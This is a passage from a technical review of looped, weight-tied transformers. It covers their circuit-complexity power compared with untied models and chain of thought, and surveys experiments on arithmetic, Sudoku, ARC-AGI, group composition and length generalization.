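The construction also needs a separate token for every triple of points, so it appends n³ blank tokens to its input. With 128 points, the model has an effective depth of 32 but uses about 2.1 million blank tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion points and describe the limit at that depth as practically unbounded, but the construction would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens for an input that size.

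### An exact match with circuit classes

These constructions suggest that each loop does the work of a constant number of circuit levels. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves a general version of this. With about log n bits of precision, a transformer run for T loops can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth proportional to T can solve. However, the theorem allows a different model for each input length, with a width that grows polynomially. It therefore shows that loops can replace circuit depth, but not that a fixed number of parameters is enough.

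Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that one set of weights is enough to solve any problem in uniform TC^d, where d is at least 1, if the transformer loops about (log n)^d times and can append polynomially many blank tokens. Transformers of this kind can solve only the problems in that class. The blank tokens hold intermediate results, so they supply the width of the equivalent circuit, and the loops supply its depth, both without adding parameters.

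Svete and colleagues extended this result to other kinds of transformer. What matters most is the number of loops and whether the precision grows with the input:

| Precision | Fixed depth | About (log n)^d loops |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC⁰ | AC^d |
| About log n bits or more | TC⁰ | TC^d |

All the classes in this table are uniform, and all the models have polynomially many blank tokens. Each token must also be able to hold at least about log n bits in total, so with constant precision the width has to grow with log n. Increasing the width further adds no capability, and neither does raising the precision above log n bits.

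One half of the proof shows that a circuit can simulate the loops. Each loop is a fixed number of layers, so a circuit can simulate it in a constant number of levels, and (log n)^d loops take about (log n)^d levels. For the other half, Svete and colleagues use the block as an interpreter for a circuit. The tokens hold the circuit's gates, and each loop evaluates every gate whose inputs are ready. The circuit may have an enormous number of gates, but the weights don't have to store them because the circuit family is uniform, so the model can compute the wiring from a short rule.

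*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou et al., 2023) uses a similar idea. The input contains a program and its data, and the looped block carries out the program's instructions as it loops. Saunshi and colleagues note that a model of this kind can simulate any Turing machine.

### What "uniformity collapse" means for tying

Svete and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length n, provided that a program with about log n bits of memory can write out its weights. At fixed depth, this freedom may make transformers stronger. With log n loops or more, it adds no capability, because the loops can do the program's calculations. They call this the "uniformity collapse".

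The same reasoning applies to a transformer with about (log n)^d layers and separate weights in each, provided that a small-memory program generates all the weights. Such a network can solve the same problems as a looped one, so untying the weights adds no computing power, although the number of layers the untied model stores grows with the input.

The theorem covers only untied networks whose weights follow a short rule. A trained language model's weights hold facts that no short rule could generate, so the counting limit still rules out any general method for replacing such models with much smaller looped ones.

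The theorem also ignores constant factors. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped model for regular languages uses twice as many layer applications as their untied one, but both count as logarithmic depth.

### Loops compared with chain of thought

A model can also take extra steps through chain of thought, writing intermediate tokens before its answer and adding each one to the input for the next step. Every step uses the same weights, so even an untied model can take more steps without adding parameters. Saunshi and colleagues describe chain of thought as a looped model that produces one token per loop.

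A looped transformer can provably simulate m steps of chain of thought in m loops. The model appends m blank tokens to the input and keeps a loop counter at every position. Attention passes the output at each position to the next one, where a feed-forward network turns it into a token, as the original model does when it generates text. The counter ensures that the positions are finalized in order. The looped model needs a constant number of extra layers and heads, and its width grows by about log(n + m), where n is the input length.

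The simulation wastes computation. An ordinary model stores its earlier calculations, so it processes about 1,100 tokens for an input of 100 tokens and a chain of 1,000 tokens. The looped model processes all 1,100 positions in each of its 1,000 loops, for a total of 1.1 million.

Looping takes fewer sequential steps than chain of thought when many calculations can happen at once. Xu and Sato represent a computation as a graph in which each node depends on earlier ones. Chain of thought computes the nodes one at a time, so the number of steps is proportional to the size of the graph. A looped transformer computes a whole level at once, so the number of loops is proportional to the graph's depth, provided the intermediate results fit into the memory of n tokens. Composing 1,024 group elements from left to right takes 1,023 written steps, while a looped model needs ten loops. But the looped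 model processes every token in every loop, about 10,000 in total, compared with about 2,000 for chain of thought. With blocks of the same size, looping therefore takes about five times as much arithmetic.

A fixed-depth transformer that writes only about log n tokens can't solve problems outside TC⁰, because a circuit can try every possible chain of tokens in parallel, check which one the model would write, and use the answer that goes with it. A chain of ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, has only 1,024 possible versions. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about n^(log₂ V) possible chains, which is polynomial in n. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about n^15.6, so this is a limit on the class of problems rather than a practical way to replace a short chain of thought.

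The known results, for transformers with about log n bits of precision, are as follows:

| Model | Extra steps | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, with polynomial padding | none | exactly TC⁰ |
| Fixed depth, with chain of thought | about log n tokens | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Looped, with polynomial padding | about log n loops | exactly TC¹ |
| Looped, with polynomial padding | about (log n)^d loops | exactly TC^d |
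| Fixed depth, with chain of thought | polynomially many tokens | exactly P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Long chains of thought are therefore at least as powerful as (log n)^d loops, and probably more powerful. Xu and Sato compare loops and chains of thought at the same number of steps. If TC^d is larger than TC^(d−1), then (log n)^d loops can solve strictly more problems than (log n)^d written tokens.

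Chain of thought has an advantage on tasks that require random choice. Xu and Sato consider problems with many valid solutions, where the model has to pick each with roughly equal probability. Sampling tokens provides the randomness this needs, while the looped transformers they study always give the same output for the same input.

### What the separations depend on

With log n bits of precision, the advantage of looped models over fixed-depth ones depends on unproved conjectures. If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, a fixed-depth transformer with enough blank tokens could compose sequences of A₅ elements of any length. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for depth-three threshold circuits. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open problem whether TC⁰ equals P. A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would have settled that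 problem.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs in November 2026 that VP differs from VNP. This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question and concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The result doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

With constant precision, proved results imply that a transformer whose number of loops grows with the input can compute functions that a fixed-depth transformer can't. Parity is composition in a group with two elements, so Saunshi and colleagues' construction computes it by looping one layer ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. For 1,024 bits, the layer has width 36 and ten hidden units. A fixed-depth transformer with constant precision is limited to AC⁰, even if its width grows polynomially, so it can't compute parity for all lengths. The looped model still needs different weights for each length,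 because its width grows with log n.

The exact results also idealise the transformer. Many of the proofs use hard attention, in which a token attends only to the tokens with the highest score. Svete and colleagues show that ordinary softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all tokens, can imitate hard attention, but their construction adjusts the model to the input length. It is unclear whether softmax attention can do this with one set of weights for all lengths. Svete and colleagues also assume fixed-point numbers and warn that their results may not carry over to the floating-point numbers that most models use. They do not claim that training would find the weights.

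The theorems also require the loop count to grow with the input. Nanbeige 4.2 always runs its 22 layers twice, so circuit theory treats it as a 44-layer transformer, with the same TC⁰ limit as any other fixed-depth model. That limit concerns inputs of unbounded length. If a model accepts at most a million tokens, twenty rounds of pairing are always enough, and an untied network can have a separate group of layers for each round. The advantage of looping is then that it stores fewer parameters.

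## On puzzles and arithmetic, do looped models beat untied models of equal size?

On puzzles and arithmetic, trained looped models usually beat untied models with the same number of parameters, often by a wide margin. In most of these experiments the untied model is also much shallower, so depth alone could explain the result. A few recent experiments on Sudoku include enough baselines to separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

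### Addition, chains of references and small maths problems

Saunshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three tasks. The models had to give the answer directly, without writing any intermediate steps.

In the addition task, the model adds as many as 32 three-digit numbers. In the chain task, it follows 16 or 32 hops of p-hop induction through a string of 256 letters. The string uses an alphabet of only four letters, so guessing scores at least 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hardest version of each task. The looped models repeat their layers to reach an effective depth of 12 on the addition task and 6 on the chain task.

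| Stored layers | 32 numbers, run once | 32 numbers, looped | 32 hops, run once | 32 hops, looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 49.0 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 99.5 | 59.4 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 60.7 | 96.6 | 73.0 | 99.5 |
| 6 | – | – | 99.6 | – |
| 12 | 100.0 | – | – | – |

A single layer looped 12 times added 32 numbers almost perfectly, while the same layer run once never got the sum right. The looped layer nearly matched an untied model with 12 times as many parameters. The looped layer scored 99.9% on sums of 24 numbers, a length not in the training data. On the chain task, one layer looped six times was enough for 32 hops, one loop fewer than the hand-built solution uses.

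The third task is a symbolic version of school maths problems. A problem might read a := 4, b := a, c := a + b, with c as the question. All arithmetic is modulo 7, so the answer is 1 and guessing scores about 14%. Saunshi and colleagues limited the chain of dependencies to four steps. They trained enough combinations of stored layers and loops to sort the scores by effective depth:

| Effective depth | 1 stored layer | 2 stored layers | 4 stored layers | 8 stored layers |
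|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 52.3 | 54.0 | – | – |
| 4 | 69.9 | 66.9 | 71.3 | – |
| 8 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 73.2 |

Models of the same depth score within 4.4 points of each other, even though those at depth 8 differ by a factor of eight in parameters. Going from one loop to eight raises the one-layer model's score by almost 49 points. Accuracy on this task depends almost entirely on depth, and it matters little whether the layers are new or repeated.

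These results can't show that tying itself helps, because the equal-parameter baseline for the 1⊗12 model has only one layer. The comparison lacks a baseline that matches both parameters and depth, which would be an untied 12-layer model about 3.5 times narrower. The untied models with equal depth show only that tying barely reduces performance on these tasks.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares two models of equal depth on logical deduction, one that loops a single layer eight times and one with eight separate layers. Over three training runs of each, the looped model was significantly better only in versions of the architecture that included a feed-forward network. On problems that need six deduction steps, the looped model's answer tended to settle before the sixth loop, so a looped model can apparently learn shortcuts instead of the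 step-by-step procedure that its architecture suggests.

### Sudoku with 0.8 million parameters

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult puzzles, as a test for small looped models. A conventional solver program backtracks from a wrong guess an average of 22 times per puzzle. The training set has only 1,000 puzzles, which researchers usually expand by swapping digits and rearranging the grid. The test set has 422,786 puzzles, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right.

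In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer to solve these puzzles by elimination. The input lists the digits still possible in each cell. In each call, the network scores these digits, and the solver removes those with low scores. If some cells are still undecided, the solver fills one with the highest-scoring digit and calls the network again. When the network detects a contradiction, the solver restarts from the original puzzle. It runs 64 of these searches in parallel for up to 1,000 rounds and gives no answer if none succeeds.

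The standard network is a 4⊗16 model of width 128, with about 0.8 million parameters. After 2,000 training steps it solved 99.94% of test puzzles. Davis and colleagues then varied the loop count, and separately spread the same 0.8 million parameters over more and narrower untied layers. Sorting their results by effective depth gives a fully matched comparison at three depths:

| Effective depth per call | Looped model, width 128 | Accuracy (%) | Untied model | Accuracy (%) |
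|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4⊗1 | 47.9 | the same model | 47.9 |
| 8 | 4⊗2 | 93.4 | 8 layers, width 92 | 73.2 |
| 16 | 4⊗4 | 99.7 | 16 layers, width 64 | 41.4 |
| 32 | 4⊗8 | 99.98 | 32 layers, width 44 | 30.5 |

At equal parameters and depth, the looped model beats the untied one by 20 to 69 points. This is better evidence for looping than the arithmetic results, but it exaggerates the advantage. All these models trained for 2,000 steps, so the looped ones used roughly two, four and seven times as much training compute. The narrow models also trained erratically. The standard deviation across three runs of the 32-layer model was about 18 points, which suggests that training often failed to find good weights.

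Davis and colleagues also compared models with about the same training compute, by giving more training steps to the models that use less compute per step. All the models in this table trained on the 1,000 puzzles.

| Model | Width | Parameters | Training steps | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4⊗16 | 128 | 0.8 million | 2,000 | 99.94 | 0 of 30,720 |
| Looped 4⊗2 | 128 | 0.8 million | 16,000 | 99.81 | 1 of 12,288 |
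| Untied, 4 layers | 128 | 0.8 million | 32,000 | 89.15 | 0 of 2,902 |
| Untied, 8 layers | 128 | 1.6 million | 16,000 | 99.40 | 25 of 12,288 |
| Untied, 16 layers | 128 | 3.2 million | 8,000 | 99.69 | 17 of 12,288 |
| Untied, 4 layers | 256 | 3.2 million | 8,000 | 61.45 | 0 of 781 |

Most of the gap between the looped and untied models disappears here. The untied four-layer model rises from 47.9% to 89.15% with 16 times as many steps, and the deeper untied models come within 0.6 points of the looped one, but with two to four times as many parameters. The 4⊗4 model from the earlier table reaches the same accuracy as the 16-layer untied model with a quarter of the parameters and a quarter of the training compute.

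More data helped the untied models only a little. With all 3.8 million available training puzzles and four times the compute, the four-layer model reached 97.6% and the 16-layer model 99.78%. Neither matched the looped model trained on 1,000 puzzles.

The 4⊗2 model and the untied eight-layer model have the same width, depth and number of training steps, but the looped model did slightly better with half the parameters. However, looped models also receive the puzzle again at every loop, and they are trained with a loss on the output of every loop, while an untied model has a single loss at the end. When Davis and colleagues applied the loss only to the last of the 16 loops, accuracy fell from 99.93% to 99.72%, about the same as the 16-layer untied model. Such a small advantage might come from applying the loss at every loop.

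All of these models involve looping, because the solver calls the network repeatedly on its own output. Without that outer search, the untied models would presumably do worse. The untied four-layer model that solved 47.9% of puzzles needed 169 calls for each one it solved, compared with 3.9 for the 4⊗16 model.

Looping also did not reduce the compute needed to run the solver. The 16-layer untied model made 7.0 calls per solved puzzle, but each call ran only 16 layers, compared with 64 for the 4⊗16 model. The 4⊗16 model therefore used more than twice as much compute per solved puzzle. With eight loops instead of 16, the looped model made 3.5 calls per solved puzzle and used about the same compute as the untied model.

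### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Much of the recent interest in small looped models began with Wang and colleagues' Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters in two four-layer transformer modules, each with its own state. In each round, the model runs the low-level module twice and then the high-level module once, and it does this sequence two times. It can run up to 16 rounds, each starting from the states the last one left, so a puzzle passes through up to 384 layers.

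Storing every intermediate state for training would take a lot of memory at that depth. HRM avoids this by computing a loss and updating the weights after every round, and by backpropagating only through the last run of each module. A small extra output learns when to stop.

Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an untied eight-layer transformer of the same size. After training on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, HRM solved 55% of the test set and the transformer solved none. On Maze-Hard, which asks for the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, HRM solved 74.5% and the transformer solved none. With the full 3.8 million Sudoku training puzzles, the transformer solved 16.9% and HRM solved nearly all. The two models have the same number of parameters but very different depths, because HRM reuses its weights to run 384 layers while the transformer runs 8.

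Wang and colleagues attribute HRM's gains to its hierarchy of two modules, but later experiments suggest that they come from repetition instead. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer with a single state and looped it 16 times. It solved 51.4% of 500 held-out Sudoku puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while the same eight layers run once never exceeded 0.4%. The 51.4% is unreliable because it comes from the best of several checkpoints, selected on those same 500 puzzles, and the score fell to 25.4% two training epochs later. Even that lower score is far above the unlooped model's.

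### Where the gains on ARC-AGI come from

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark gives a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a rule, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, compared with 21% for the transformer of equal size. The organisation that runs the benchmark then tested HRM on hidden tasks, and HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

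ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested a version of HRM that replaced its two modules with a regular transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, including the outer rounds. This version came within about 5 points of the original. The number of rounds mattered much more. Allowing a second round in training raised accuracy by 13 points, and accuracy doubled between one round and eight.

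Extra depth at test time explains only part of this. ARC Prize ran a model trained with up to 16 rounds for a single round. It scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one round, although both did the same amount of computation per puzzle at test time. Training with repetition had therefore led to better weights, possibly because the model sees the same puzzle from many different starting states and receives a correction each time.

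ARC Prize also found that HRM learns each test task's rule during training, from that task's example pairs. Training on the 400 evaluation tasks alone still gave 31%, compared with 41% when the training set also included 560 other tasks. The scores are better evidence of how well a small network can fit particular tasks than of general reasoning ability.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, compared looped and untied transformers of many shapes on ARC-AGI-1. The models of width 512 give both an equal-parameter and an equal-depth comparison:

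| Model | Stored layers | Effective depth | Tasks solved with one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Untied | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Untied | 32 | 32 | 23.8 |
| Looped 2⊗8 | 2 | 16 | 36.3 |
| Looped 4⊗8 | 4 | 32 | 40.0 |

The 4⊗8 model beats the untied four-layer model, which has the same number of parameters, by 35 points. It also beats the untied 32-layer model, which has eight times as many, by 16 points. The 32-layer model is as deep as the 4⊗8 model, so the second gap must come from training.

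Gao and colleagues attribute the looped model's advantage to the inductive bias of repetition and say that the advantage holds at equal compute. But their compute figures count only the eight inner loops. The looped model also sits inside an outer loop of up to 16 rounds, so the budgets are equal only if the untied models had that outer loop too. They also count parameters in proportion to width rather than to its square, which makes their comparisons between widths less reliable than those at a single width.

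### One small network instead of two larger ones

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps two lists of numbers for each puzzle cell, a current answer and a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad six times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the scratchpad to update the answer. It repeats this sequence three times per round, which amounts to 42 layers, and can run up to 16 rounds.

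TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters, while HRM solved 55% with 27 million. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part at a time:

| Design | Parameters | Layers per round | Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared two-layer network | 5 million | 42 | 87.4 |
| Separate two-layer networks for scratchpad and answer | 10 million | 42 | 82.4 |
| One shared four-layer network, fewer loops | 10 million | 48 | 79.5 |
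| One shared two-layer network, fewer loops | 5 million | 12 | 73.7 |

The separate networks run as many layers as the shared one and store twice as many parameters, but they score 5 points lower on new puzzles. Doubling the number of stored layers and looping them less lowers the score by 8 points at about the same depth.

Depth also matters, but only up to a point. Reducing the depth of the same network from 42 layers per round to 12 lowers accuracy by about 14 points. Accuracy rose from 63.2% at 7 layers per round to 81.9% at 20 and 87.4% at 42, then fell to 84.2% at 72.

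Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that sharing weights helps by limiting overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones, but has no theory to support this. The explanation is consistent with the small training set and with the fact that adding capacity through a mixture-of-experts network also made the results much worse.

Even a small looped model can overfit, though. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) removed TRM's separate answer state and found that by the end of training, the network solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but at most 57.4% of the test puzzles. They restored the performance by using a single state in which some entries change quickly and others slowly, and reading the answer only from the slow ones. With as many parameters and as much compute as TRM, this version scored 3.8 points higher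 on Sudoku-Extreme than their own well-tuned TRM.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because results for the same model vary widely between papers. On the same benchmark, Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 87.4% for TRM and Glass and colleagues report 88.3%, but Davis and colleagues measured 79.5% from a public reproduction, and Gao and colleagues got 66.8% when they reran the official code. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives one score per design, so the 5-point advantage of one shared network over two is suggestive at best. The gaps between looped and single-pass models are ten times as large.

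### Why extra parameters do not substitute for loops

Untied models gained more from depth than from width, which suggests that parameter count was not what limited them on these tasks. Davis and colleagues compared untied models with 3.2 million parameters and about the same training compute. A 16-layer model solved 99.69% of the puzzles, while a model with four wider layers solved 61.45%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with the full Sudoku training set, where overfitting is less of a problem. Deepening an untied transformer improved its results and widening it did not, although even very deep ones stayed far below HRM.

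In Sudoku, filling one cell can rule out digits in others, which can then settle further cells, so a solver has to make a chain of deductions, each depending on the last. Every step uses the same rules, which take few parameters to store. Looping helps on tasks like this because the main limit is depth, and looping adds depth without adding parameters.

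## Does reusing the same weights help, apart from the added depth?

Most of the looped models that beat untied models of the same size were also deeper. Testing whether reuse itself helps requires holding depth fixed and changing only the number of distinct layers. Zhang and colleagues did this with small transformers on a task that takes many dependent steps.

### Varying only the number of distinct layers

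The task is to compute prefix products in a group. The model receives a sequence of group elements and, at each position, has to give the composition of all the elements so far. If the elements are quarter turns, the answers for "left, left, right" are "left, half turn, left". Every position has its own correct answer, so the score measures how far along the sequence a model gets.

Zhang and colleagues used two groups for this experiment, S₄ and A₅. S₄ consists of all 24 rearrangements of four objects. It is solvable, so in circuit terms it is easier than A₅. A₅ also has a larger composition table to learn, with 3,600 entries to S₄'s 576.

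Every model ran 12 layers, with the number of distinct layers ranging from one (1⊗12, fully tied) to twelve (12⊗1, fully untied). In the constant-width regime, the fully untied model had about ten times as many parameters as the fully tied one. In the matched regime, Zhang and colleagues kept the parameter count the same by narrowing the layers as the number of distinct layers grew. The 12⊗1 model is therefore a baseline with equal depth in the first regime, and with equal depth and parameter count in the second.

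The models trained on sequences of up to 32 elements. The table gives the fraction of correct positions on sequences of 64, averaged over three training runs.

| Group | Regime | 1⊗12 | 2⊗6 | 3⊗4 | 4⊗3 | 6⊗2 | 12⊗1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | Constant width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| S₄ | Matched parameters | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A₅ | Constant width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
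| A₅ | Matched parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With matched parameter counts, the fully tied model beat the fully untied one on both groups. On A₅, every matched model with three or more distinct layers stayed at 0.05, which Zhang and colleagues treat as chance. They argue that a model needs the inductive bias of weight reuse to learn A₅ at all and to handle longer sequences in S₄.

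The scores are too low to support such a strong conclusion, since none of these models came close to solving the task at this length. If a model solves the first few positions and guesses the rest, a score of 0.21 on S₄ means it solved about 11 of the 64 positions, and 0.15 means about 7. On A₅, 0.10 means about 5 positions and 0.05 means about 2.

Partial tying also did better than full tying, with the 2⊗6 model getting the best matched score on both groups (0.28 and 0.15). If reuse itself helped, the model that reuses its weights the most should have done best. Some similarity between layers may be enough, in which case a training penalty that pushes layers towards each other might work as well.

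The constant-width scores suggest that the main problem is narrowing the layers to save parameters. If the tied model has a width of 128, like the other small models in the paper, the parameter-matched 3⊗4 model has a width of about 74 and the untied one about 37. On A₅, the 3⊗4 model scores 0.05 at the reduced width and 0.17 at full width. At full width, every model with more than one distinct layer beats the fully tied one, so untying alone does no harm in this experiment.

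Luck also matters, because training on A₅ often fails. In a related experiment with one loop per element, 8 of 22 tied models learned the task and the rest never got past the second position. At that success rate, all three runs in a cell would fail about a quarter of the time, so one bad cell means little. Twelve failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so the failure of all four matched models with three or more distinct layers is probably real. (Zhang and colleagues count nine failed runs, although four cells of three runs make twelve.)

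The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that, with depth and parameters both fixed, a few wide layers applied repeatedly work better than twelve narrow layers applied once each.

### The solution that training finds

Zhang and colleagues also looked at how their tied models solve the task by decoding an answer at every position after every loop. The correct answers started at the left end of the sequence, and each loop added a fixed number of positions, v, which was about the same for short and long sequences. They call the moving edge of the solved region a frontier.

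The speed of the frontier depends on the training budget. A model that has to handle n elements in T loops needs a speed of at least n/T, and the S₄ models learned almost exactly that speed:

| Loops in training | Speed needed | Speed learned |
|---|---|---|
| Two per element | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| One per element | 1 | 1.00 |
| One for every two elements | 2 | 2.00 |
| One for every four elements | 4 | 4.00 |

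Zhang and colleagues present this as an empirical regularity because they did not search for faster solutions that would have been equally easy to learn. The regularity also has limits. On A₅, models that needed a speed of 4 reached only about 2.5, and on parity the speed never fell below 1, however many loops the model had.

To check that the computation depends on the frontier, they replaced the state at one position after one loop and ran the remaining loops as usual. This damaged only later positions that the frontier had not yet passed.

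This is much slower than the best solution a looped model can represent. By composing neighbours in pairs, a looped transformer can handle 1,024 elements in ten loops, while a frontier that moves four positions per loop needs 256. Pairwise composition requires information about each element's position, but adding learned position labels did not change the solution the models learned. Liu and colleagues had found that ordinary transformers learn parallel solutions to such tasks, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that tying steers training towards a serial one. Their evidence is indirect because it compares their tied models with another team's untied ones.

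The models also failed for reasons unrelated to circuit depth. S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, is as hard as A₅ in circuit terms, but no model learned it under the standard training schedule. The obstacle was its 14,400-entry composition table. When Zhang and colleagues first trained models on pairs of elements until they knew the table, and then on longer sequences, all ten runs succeeded. These models got at least 92% of sequences entirely right when the sequences were twice as long as those in training.

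A model can also carry its solution over to a different number of loops. Zhang and colleagues took models that had learned A₅ with one loop per element and continued training them with far fewer loops. All four runs succeeded, and the frontier's speed rose from 1 to 2.

### Running more loops than in training

A frontier with speed v reaches position i after about i/v loops. If the model stops too soon, the early positions are right and the late ones are wrong. Running more loops lets the frontier reach the end without new weights or further training. An untied 12-layer network can't be extended this way because it has no weights for a thirteenth layer.

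The table gives the fraction of correct positions for different numbers of loops at test time.

| Model | Length | 4 loops | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, few loops in training | 32 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| S₅, one loop per element in training | 32 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 | – |
| S₅, one loop per element in training | 64 | – | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
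| A₅, moved from many loops to few | 32 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The S₅ model has a speed of 1, so after 16 loops it should have solved 16 of 32 positions, and it scores 0.51. The S₄ model trained with about eight loops for sequences of this length. It gets 69% of positions right at eight loops and 97% at 16.

After 16 loops, though, the S₄ model gets worse, and the A₅ model falls to 0.13 by loop 48. Overthinking is this loss of correct answers when a model runs more loops than it needs. In these experiments it mostly affected models trained with few loops. Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping after n/v loops, when the frontier should have reached the end. They estimate v from sequences of the training length, and the resulting loop count came close to the best one they found by trying every count.

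### From short problems to long ones

Extra loops matter most when the test problems are harder than the training problems. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues compared tied and untied networks in this setting in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021). They used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines only neighbouring positions. One task was prefix sums, where each output bit is 1 if the input up to that point contains an odd number of ones. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on 40-bit strings. The other task was solving mazes, with 9×9 mazes for training and 13×13 mazes for testing.

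| Task | Effective depth | Tied (% solved) | Untied (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit prefix sums | 40 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| 40-bit prefix sums | 44 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| 40-bit prefix sums | 48 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| 13×13 mazes | 20 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| 13×13 mazes | 44 | 29.7 | 22.5 |

The untied baselines are as deep as the tied networks but have separate weights for each repeat of the block. The tied networks did better despite having far fewer parameters, and depth can't explain the difference. The advantage is modest, and within the noise on the shallowest prefix-sum networks.

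Running more loops at test time made a much larger difference, with the tied networks solving over 90% of the longer strings. On mazes, networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the large ones, and five more loops raised this to over 70%.

In a convolutional network, extra layers also let each output depend on inputs further away. To rule this out as the explanation, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the tied networks with untied ones whose outputs could depend on inputs equally far away. The untied networks still did much worse. The tied networks also settled the early bits first and moved along the string, much like the frontier in Zhang and colleagues' transformers.

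For transformers, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, made the loop count depend on the input length in training as well. They chose tasks that can be solved by repeating a fixed step about once per symbol. For parity, each loop shifts the input by one position and combines the next bit with a running answer, so n bits take n loops. The model trained on problems with fewer than 20 symbols and got feedback only on its answer after the right number of loops. Because the training problems varied in length, the same block had to work for one loop, two loops and so on, which encourages it to learn a step that can repeat.

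The looped model solved parity almost perfectly on strings of more than 40 digits. It also handled addition and copying on inputs ten symbols beyond the training length, where an ordinary transformer failed. The ordinary transformer had 20 times as many layers as the looped block, to match the looped model's greatest depth during training.

Fan and colleagues also tested a tied model that always ran 20 loops. It did better than the untied model on addition, copying and multiplication, so reuse gave some benefit even with a fixed loop count, but it did worse than the model with an adjustable count. The comparison isn't entirely even, because only the adjustable model received the correct number of steps for each training problem, and it produced its whole answer at once instead of one token at a time. In the main results it also received the step count at test time, but it usually did about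 as well when Fan and colleagues instead ran it for many loops and picked the loop where it was most confident.

### Why extra loops can destroy a solution

Early looped networks could not run much longer than they had in training. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) named this problem overthinking and proposed two remedies in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*.

One remedy, called recall, feeds the original problem into the block at every loop. Without it, the state holds the only copy of the problem, and small errors in each loop can gradually corrupt that copy. The other remedy runs the network for a random number of loops during training, then trains it to produce the solution after a further random number of loops, starting from the resulting state. The block therefore can't learn behavior specific to the fifth loop, for example, and it is trained to continue from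 imperfect states.

With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30 loops solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 loops. Networks without recall solved almost none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 83% of 59×59 mazes with recall alone and 97% with both changes. Untied networks as deep as a 30-loop model failed completely on the 59×59 mazes. The tied networks solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, using 2,000 loops, or about 10,000 layers.

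These networks avoid overthinking because their state settles at a fixed point that further loops don't change. Bansal and colleagues tested whether this point depends on the problem or on the path the network took to it. They ran a network on one maze for 50 loops, then kept its state and switched the input to a different maze. Networks with recall solved the new maze.

Looped transformers have not matched this range. Zhang and colleagues trained four on the same 32-bit prefix sums. Two of them got 100% and 96% of 128-bit strings fully correct but none at 256 bits, and the other two already failed at 64 bits. They suggest that convolution helps because each position exchanges information only with its neighbours, which protects solved positions from interference by distant ones. Attention lets every position affect every other.

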